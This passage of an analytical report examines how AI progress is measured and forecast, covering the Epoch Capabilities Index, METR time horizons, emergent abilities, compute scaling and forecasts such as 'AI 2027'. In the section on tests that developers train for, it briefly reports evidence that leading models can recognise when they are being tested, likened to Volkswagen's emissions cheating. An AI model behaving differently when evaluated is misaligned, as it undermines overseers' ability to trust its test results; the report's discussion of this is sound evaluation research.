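A small gain in reliability on each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. METR's test runs from very short tasks to long ones, so a model improving at a constant rate could seem to speed up when it reached the long tasks. If so, the agreement between the ECI and METR's chart would be weak evidence, because both would have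 the same flaw.

The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own steepness, which should correct for this. But it can distinguish steeper tests from faster progress only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, and the critics doubt that assumption.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers the best evidence on the other side. It examined four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
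- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. For the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

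More frequent model releases alone don't explain the apparent acceleration in AI progress. They would make the best score rise in more frequent steps, which could look like a speedup, but Epoch AI's conclusions held when it filled in daily values between releases.

The objection about newer tests remains open, because Epoch AI didn't test it. WeirdML, the one measure that uses a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration, as the critics would expect. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in speed. The three measures that did accelerate aren't fully independent, since FrontierMath problems count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three also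 concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

Ho and colleagues had earlier tested a similar method on simulated data in which the rate of progress never changed, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times faster in spring 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. The 2026 study used a different and more careful method, so that false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it directly.

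The safest finding is that reasoning models were better, because it depends only on the order of the scores. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI (interval 140.9 to 143.7). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later without a reasoning stage, scored 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4). Stretching the scale would not change that order. The claim that progress has since been two to three times as fast is much less certain, because it also requires a point to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's latest analysis compares the current 14 points a year with 6 for non-reasoning models, whereas its earlier analysis used the rate before the change, 8 points a year.

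### Tests that developers train for

Incentives add a further problem, because AI companies care a great deal about their scores. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI tests are not external to the systems they measure, because the same companies, incentives and competition shape both. It builds on an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, now usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

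The essay's examples include test questions that ended up in training data. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into the training set, and Meta's Llama 2 had a similar problem. This makes it hard to tell how much of a gain in scores comes from ability and how much from familiarity with the questions. The essay also cites evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. It compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test ended.

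A model's parameters usually stay fixed during an evaluation, so the essay goes too far when it claims that AI models adapt to a test while they are taking it. The adaptation happens when developers train the next version, and until then a new, secret test can give a fair reading. The essay's broader point still holds, because developers will eventually train for whatever kind of problem a popular test contains, even if they never see the questions.

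The essay recommends going beyond better tests by regularly reviewing whether each test still measures what it was meant to, giving every major evaluation an expiry date, and using several measures instead of a combined score. It argues that a single score hides trade-offs, since a model may improve on one measure while getting worse on another. That criticism applies to the ECI, though Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

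AI developers can tune a model to score well on a test, whereas measuring carbon dioxide in the air doesn't change how much is there. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its cars to emit less during laboratory tests, which researchers exposed by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Data on how AI performs in real work could provide a similar check, but most of it belongs to AI companies.

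### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

The best counterargument is that people built useful thermometers long before they understood temperature. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers by 1714, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose an absolute scale until 1848. Between those dates, nobody could prove that equal steps on a thermometer were equal steps in temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so two thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could disagree in the middle. Scientists compared and improved their instruments and used the results to build a better theory, which led to better instruments.

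Researchers could treat the AI scales like early thermometers, using them to rank models even if the units are uneven. A ranking is enough to measure some useful things, such as how long one company takes to match another. The Chinese company Z.ai first passed GPT-5's ECI score with GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Stretching the scale would not change that lag, as long as the order was right. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can run a model on the same question thousands of times without fatigue affecting its answers.

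AI researchers lack the kind of fixed points that early thermometer makers had. Anyone could check a thermometer against melting ice or boiling water. The ECI is instead anchored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, two closed models that their developers can withdraw. Models with published weights would last longer as reference points, but even they wouldn't show that the step between two models equals the step between two others.

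Climate scientists also follow several indicators, and the global average temperature is itself a weighted average of thousands of local readings. So the lack of a single quantity is no reason to give up on measuring AI progress. But the thermometers all use the same unit, and physics explains why the climate indicators should move together. Warmer water expands, for instance, so ocean heat raises sea level by an amount scientists can calculate. In AI, the links between compute, benchmark scores and time horizons are fitted curves, and Epoch AI reported the rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling only for the time of the index's launch.

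## The missing link from compute to dangerous capability

Climate sensitivity converts a rise in carbon dioxide into an expected warming. An AI counterpart would convert a rise in effective compute into an expected rise in some dangerous ability. It would need a defined outcome, a standard increase in compute (one doubling) and an error range. For example, each doubling of effective compute might lengthen the network break-ins a model can complete by 40%, with a range of 25 to 55%. Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for break-ins or any other dangerous ability.

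Charney's group went from gas to watts to degrees with physics at each step. Getting from FLOP to harm takes four links, and the evidence gets thinner along the chain:

1. More compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss raises its test scores.
3. Higher test scores go with greater ability outside the test.
4. Greater ability leads to more harm.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss well from its training compute. With Hoffmann's constants, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a formula of the same kind. Dangerous capabilities are harder to predict from loss.

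### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Danny Hernandez and his co-author Dario Amodei had published the 2018 compute chart. For example, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%.

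Loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly, because it averages over everything a model might write, and any one task is a tiny part of that. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, since the conditions on a given day are harder to predict than the seasonal average. Their examples were fairly harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. They also noted that people can type anything into a language model, so its developer may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it.

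*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. The table lists the training compute at which some of these abilities appeared.

| Ability | Model | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
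| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions built around common misconceptions | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest compute threshold is about 28,000 times the lowest. Thresholds also depend on the model. LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP for the arithmetic test that GPT-3 began to pass at 2 × 10²². Wei and colleagues stressed that these thresholds aren't fixed and that better training data could lower them.

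The last row of the table shows how hard it was to predict the next jump in ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a different kind of model of about the same size. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

### Whether the jumps are real

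*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that new abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how researchers score the tests. If a model must get all five digits of an answer right, it succeeds 3% of the time when its chance on each digit is 50%, and 59% of the time when that chance is 90%. The test score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply while the chance per digit climbs steadily.

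Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many corrections each answer needed, the jump became a smooth rise. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, which a short test had been too coarse to detect. In the BIG-bench collection, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give full marks or none. When they rescored some of LaMDA's answers with a rule that gives partial credit, the jumps disappeared. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing harsh scoring rules.

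Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved at model sizes where scores were still no better than chance. But they objected that scores also jump on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and that they couldn't predict from a smooth loss curve where a jump would come.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tests whether jumps in performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test depend on the measure used. The researchers compared the share of correct answers with two smooth measures, including the probability the model gave to the right choice. All three began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported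 jumps but not all. Other studies have found sharp changes in smooth measures and in models' internal workings during a single training run.

The work of Schaeffer and colleagues is mostly good news for forecasters. If they give small models partial credit on a task and know how many steps it has, they can estimate when success on the whole task will rise sharply. But danger often depends on completing the whole task. An attacker has little use for a break-in that completes only four of five steps, so the danger can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill has grown smoothly. The method also requires knowing which simpler skills to watch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this an underdeveloped research area and notes that it is unclear whether simpler abilities always appear before dangerous ones and predict them.

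### Predicting scores from compute

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Owen (2024) fitted such curves to BIG-bench and MMLU results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains the shape. If an answer has T tokens and the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of getting it all right is about e^(−LT). When that chance is high, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving the errors means halving the reducible loss. With Hoffmann's scaling-law constants, that takes about 90 times the compute, whether accuracy rises from 90% to 95% or from 95% to 97.5%.

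In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well compute predicts benchmark scores. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted formulas to the older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. They typically missed by 11.9 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from compute, and by 12.5 when they used only release date. They did best when they first predicted a general ability score and then used it to predict the benchmark score. With this method, release date was the better predictor, with a typical miss of 8.2 points against 10.5 for compute.

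The test covered few leading models, so the differences are noisy, but a model's FLOP was little more informative than its release month. The release date is probably informative because it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

More recent studies disagree about how closely benchmark scores follow training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a formula for benchmark accuracy as a direct function of training FLOP and reports that accuracy scales predictably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which scores were noisy, varied by benchmark and were only weakly related to loss, partly because developers use different data and designs. It therefore models the score a developer could realistically attain with a given amount of compute. Both results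 can hold if compute roughly limits the score a model can reach and many models score below that limit.

### Compute and time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) come closest to measuring how sensitive capability is to compute. To compare models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, they used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They found that the time horizon rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. Doubling compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 1.37, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

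This counts as a sensitivity figure because it has a defined outcome and a standard step in the input, but its foundations are weak. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured only the Llama ones directly, less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened at the top. They found that correcting for the largest Llama models having trained on too little text for their size removed only some of the flattening, and they didn't consider the evidence decisive.

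Their figure also doesn't match the simplest theory. If a long task consists of many independent steps, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, as Fogelson and colleagues explain. If that error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss on web text, doubling the horizon would take 90 times the compute, about 20 times as much as the Llama and Qwen results imply. Errors on each step of a software task presumably fall much faster than loss on web text. Nobody can yet derive the figure for time horizons from the scaling law, so it has to come from experiment.

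METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work. No comparable study seems to exist for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Pimpale and colleagues did forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and expected models to solve 55 to 66% of them by January 2026. They based the forecast on the models' release dates because developers of most leading models no longer publish compute figures.

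### From test scores to harm

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model solved 62%. Training compute was identical, so a sensitivity figure for what people can do with a model would have to specify the tools. Attackers may also build better tools than the testers did.

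Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms depend on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Below that level a model adds little danger, and far above it extra ability adds little more. Danger may therefore not rise steadily with compute, and the useful number would be the amount of effective compute at which models reach that level. Developers with fixed budgets would reach it some years after the leaders, as chips and algorithms improved.

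Other harms have no such ceiling. Attackers can keep gaining by hitting more targets or moving faster, although defenders will have better models too. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that attackers may have the advantage even if public institutions have far more compute, because designing and releasing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine. Expected harm also depends on the severity of each incident. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but each incident does three times the damage, expected harm rises by half.

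Climate sensitivity covers only warming, and researchers estimate the effects on crops and coastlines separately. An AI counterpart could reasonably cover only ability and leave harm to a separate argument, so the second and third links matter most.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Comparing one year's models with the next year's shows the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms. Climate scientists face a similar problem because methane and particle pollution also affect the temperature, but they can measure those in the air and calculate their effect. Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one.

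The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is a threefold gain each year, from a 2024 Epoch AI paper that looked mainly at pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two others. In 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a 3.5-fold gain from METR's time horizons, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

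*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. The paper fits a trend line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This "catch-up" rate includes gains from post-training, in which developers refine a pre-trained model with reinforcement learning and other methods. It probably overstates the leading developers' algorithmic progress, since followers can copy their methods and learn from their models' answers.

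Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, though relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, the gain may not carry over evenly to dangerous abilities, because data that improve a model's mathematics don't necessarily improve its knowledge of viruses.

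Some of the efficiency gain comes from compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their model. With the figures they use for OpenAI, doubling the compute for both training and experiments would eventually multiply the time horizon by about 1.5 if the number of researchers stayed the same, and by about 1.85 if their number doubled too. Climate sensitivity includes a similar feedback, the extra warming from water vapour. Anyone who publishes a comparable figure for AI would have to state whether it includes the gains from experiments.

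### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute alone can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first model in OpenAI's GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Yet GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A sensitivity calculated from those two models would be negative, implying that more compute makes AI less capable.

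Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Until September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made post-training productive enough that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for about $22 million. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and didn't have time for the experiments needed to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5.

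The answer also depends on which compute counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, including experiments, because the company's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should also count.

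Epoch AI expected the next generation to return to larger training runs, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of total training compute. On that view, GPT-5 was a one-off gain and compute still matters in the long run.

### A rough sensitivity figure

This report uses published figures to make its own rough estimate of how many ECI points each doubling of effective compute adds. The estimate covers general test performance, not dangerous capability.

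Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises 14 points a year and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. Fivefold growth is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 doublings. If growth in training compute explained the whole gain, each doubling would raise the score by 14 / 2.3, or about 6 points. Better algorithms add more doublings of effective compute each year, so each doubling accounts for fewer points.

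| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Doublings a year | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 8.2 | 1.7 |

The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the answers in the last three rows differ by a factor of only about two, because the calculation uses logarithms.

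The compute figure is uncertain because the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is at most 1.55-fold growth a year. At that rate, each doubling corresponds to 6.3 points instead of 3.6 if efficiency gains are threefold, and 2.1 points if they are 60-fold.

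The result also depends on the period. Before April 2024 the ECI rose about 8 points a year, which is 2 points per doubling if compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. With the same growth rates afterward, the sensitivity nearly doubles within a year, so it isn't close to constant. It stays at 2 only if efficiency gains sped up to more than 20-fold a year when reasoning models arrived. That is possible, and within MIRI's range, but nobody has measured the speedup separately.

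The Llama and Qwen results offer a partial check on the table's range, because they hold the algorithms fixed. Each doubling of compute produced 0.454 of a doubling in the time horizon. Epoch AI has estimated that a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points, so a doubling of compute would add about 2.3 points. This falls inside the table's range, though both inputs are rough.

Applying the same method to Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity score would come closer to measuring danger, but the result would still describe performance on tests, with whatever tools the testers used.

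### Whether anyone needs the figure

Michalak and Platt (2026) point out that climate policy didn't wait for a precise estimate of climate sensitivity, which scientists still debate. The debate continues partly because nobody can run a laboratory experiment on the whole atmosphere. AI developers can run a comparable experiment by training the same model design at ten sizes and testing each one on hacking or biology. The large companies may already have such results, but they haven't published a figure for how much dangerous capability increases with compute.

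A wide range is not an objection in itself. The range of 1.7 to 6.3 points is proportionally only a little wider than the threefold range that climate scientists worked with for decades. But Charney's group was estimating in degrees, a well-understood unit, and had physical reasons to think that the true value wasn't close to zero. The AI range is in points on an index that leans towards mathematics and programming, and a large gain on that index might come with a small or a very large gain in the ability to cause harm.

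A more serious objection is that direct tests might make the figure unnecessary. The oceans delay warming by decades, so scientists need climate sensitivity to know how much warming today's carbon dioxide will eventually bring. By contrast, a model has its abilities as soon as training ends, and evaluators can test them before release. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it cited what its agents had done and what its next model seemed likely to be able to do, rather than FLOP. *Small models, big threats* similarly calls compute an increasingly limited proxy for risk, though it warns that rules based on capability tests are hard to put into practice.

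Direct tests seem a better basis than compute for deciding whether to release a particular model, but they are less help in planning before the model exists. Companies commit money to data centres about two years ahead, and lawmakers need even longer. A test can also miss an ability that better tools would bring out.

Evaluators can get some early warning of dangerous capabilities without a formula linking them to compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests spending more compute now to learn what will later be possible with less. A tester could let today's best model make thousands of attempts at a dangerous task, at a cost few attackers could afford, and treat any success as a sign of what cheaper models will soon do. The method would miss abilities that only a better model has, since Snell and colleagues found that using more compute to answer the hardest questions made almost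 no difference.

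## What the trends predicted and who acted on them, 2025 to 2026

### METR's first trend as a forecast

In March 2025 anyone could have turned METR's new chart into a forecast. The fitted line doubled every 207 days. The most capable model on it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out that February, and its 50% time horizon is 60 minutes in the table that METR published in January 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 1.67 doublings, so the line gives

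60 × 2^1.67 ≈ 190 minutes.

The measured figure was 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.8 times as long. On the first trend, a 12-hour horizon wasn't due until March 2027.

The 60-minute figure predates METR's correction to its curve-fitting, and the 12-hour figure follows it. The correction lowered recent horizons more than older ones, so using uncorrected figures for both would widen the gap. The 12-hour figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, has bigger problems. METR found that it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when public tasks are excluded, and that allowing for noise in the task lengths could cut it by up to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave 4.8 hours, about one and a half times the forecast.

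The miss came from the growth rate, as the next table shows. Each row starts from the same 60 minutes.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon it gives for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first paper | 207 days | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Models since 2023, first task set | 165 days | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| Models since 2024, first task set | 109 days | 9 hours |
| Models since 2024, enlarged task set | 89 days | 15 hours |

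The last three rates are partly hindsight, because METR calculated them in January 2026 using models released during 2025. In March 2025 there were too few recent models to establish a faster rate, so a careful forecaster would have used the longer trend and been wrong.

The gap kept growing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The first trend gives 6.4 hours for September 2026. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks again and estimated the length of many of the new ones, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

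In 2018, Greg Brockman had expected training compute to grow tenfold a year for five more years, an extrapolation that proved wrong in the other direction. These few cases suggest that a fitted trend predicts the direction of change well but its speed poorly.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They included many numerical predictions with dates so that people could check them, and early in 2026 they graded those for the first year themselves.

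AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the items:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | By October |
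| Growth of the 80% time horizon | | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two grades because the original chart contained a plotting error. Time horizons were on schedule relative to what the group's model implied, but a third too slow relative to the curve in the chart.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Weighting every prediction equally gives a higher grade, 75%. The group was grading its own work, which warrants some suspicion, but it chose the method that gave the lower grade. It was least sure about the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but developers disclose so little that it couldn't rule one out.

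At 65% of the pace, the scenario's 2027 events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland had pushed their forecasts later over the course of 2025. In 2026 they moved them earlier again, and the table shows the two largest revisions:

| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | New median | Revised |
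|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | April |
| Lifland, same milestone | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | April |
| Lifland, AI can take over AI research | About 2030 | 2027 | November |

The April revision followed METR's chart closely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that the time-horizon trend is flawed but still the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. The two men had shortened their estimates of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 for the other.

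The November revision came mainly from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which found that benchmark scores for the company's models were rising nearly twice as fast as before. Lifland wrote that, if this is right, AI's contribution to its own development is five months ahead of "AI 2027". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance.

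That relies heavily on one report. METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, both with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Readers can't weigh most of the evidence themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

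### What other forecasters expected

People who don't extrapolate trends for a living did no better, and they erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, found that its median expert had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Participants in another survey, which asked for predictions about 2025, expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by half.

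Epoch AI reviewed that survey's results and found that participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast higher FrontierMath scores. Although the forecasts were too high, Epoch AI sees no need for forecasters as a group to change their views much. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect fast benchmark gains and still expect human-level AI to come late. A missed benchmark forecast is therefore weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than people who expect it early or late tend to claim.

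### The argument over S-curves

In February 2026, three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's exponential trend might already be ending (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until a turning point and then levels off, and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

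A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. The models nearest the turning point, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of roughly 95 and 110 minutes in METR's first task set, so the curve would level off between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling almost immediately, as even the lower end of its interval is five hours.

The fitting method made such a failure likely. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of a hundred adds almost nothing to the total error, and the last few models determine the shape of the curve. Small bumps among those models can then look like a turning point.

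In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the preprint first among forecasts that predicted an S-curve too early. Next come official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, and then United Nations projections that birth rates were about to stop falling. Alexander accepts that all exponentials bend eventually, but he complains that people keep predicting the bend for whenever they happen to be looking.

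He argues that anyone who predicts a bend should explain the process behind the trend, as an engineer can explain why a type of jet engine has a top speed. Someone with no such explanation should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, a trend that has run for t years has a chance of

s / (t + s)

of ending within the next s years. Alexander starts the trend in 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

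Lindy's law is a sensible rule, but its answer depends on when the trend began. The fast growth that made the first forecast fail dates only from 2024. If that trend is two years old, it has a 50% chance of ending within two more years. Alexander's list also includes only the predictions of a bend that came too early. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months over about five years. Lindy's law would have given that trend a 29% chance of ending within two years. It ended almost immediately, so a sceptic who predicted a bend in May 2018 would have been right.

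Samuel Hammond made a similar case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), where he counts the preprint as an example of "exponential blindness", the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day it appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The releases alone couldn't show that the preprint was wrong, though, and the debunking came only with METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

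Both critics are a little unfair to their target. Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also offered a model that multiplies a base model's ability by its reasoning ability, with each following its own sigmoid. On their fit, base ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning ability would do so in June 2026, after which only a new breakthrough could keep the trend going. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't refute that model. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, with "rapid" in its title, counts against it, but five months is a short time for a curve to flatten visibly.

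One of the chart's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### The chart against work inside AI companies

Gary Marcus objects to measuring machines by human time, which is a reason to doubt the chart whether or not the trend changes. Ramez Naam's criticism bears more directly on forecasts, because he tests them against records of real work. Agents succeed 80% of the time on internal company tasks with about nine minutes' worth of work at Google and 16 minutes' worth at OpenAI, where Naam's figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original "AI 2027" curve gives horizons that are over 100 times too long.

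A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, so an extrapolator could reply that real work is simply running a year and a half behind. Naam's answer is that it isn't keeping pace, and here OpenAI's own numbers are useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for its agents on research tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
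|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, faster than METR's first trend and slower than its latest. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. These estimates are crude, particularly at 80%, because there are only two bands a month. But they suggest that the two sides can disagree about the same company because its agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

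A working week is about 18 times as long as a little over two hours, which is at the top of the 5- to 18-fold gap that METR found between newcomers to its code and the people who maintained it. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so some of the difference between the chart and the company's records may come from whose working times were used.

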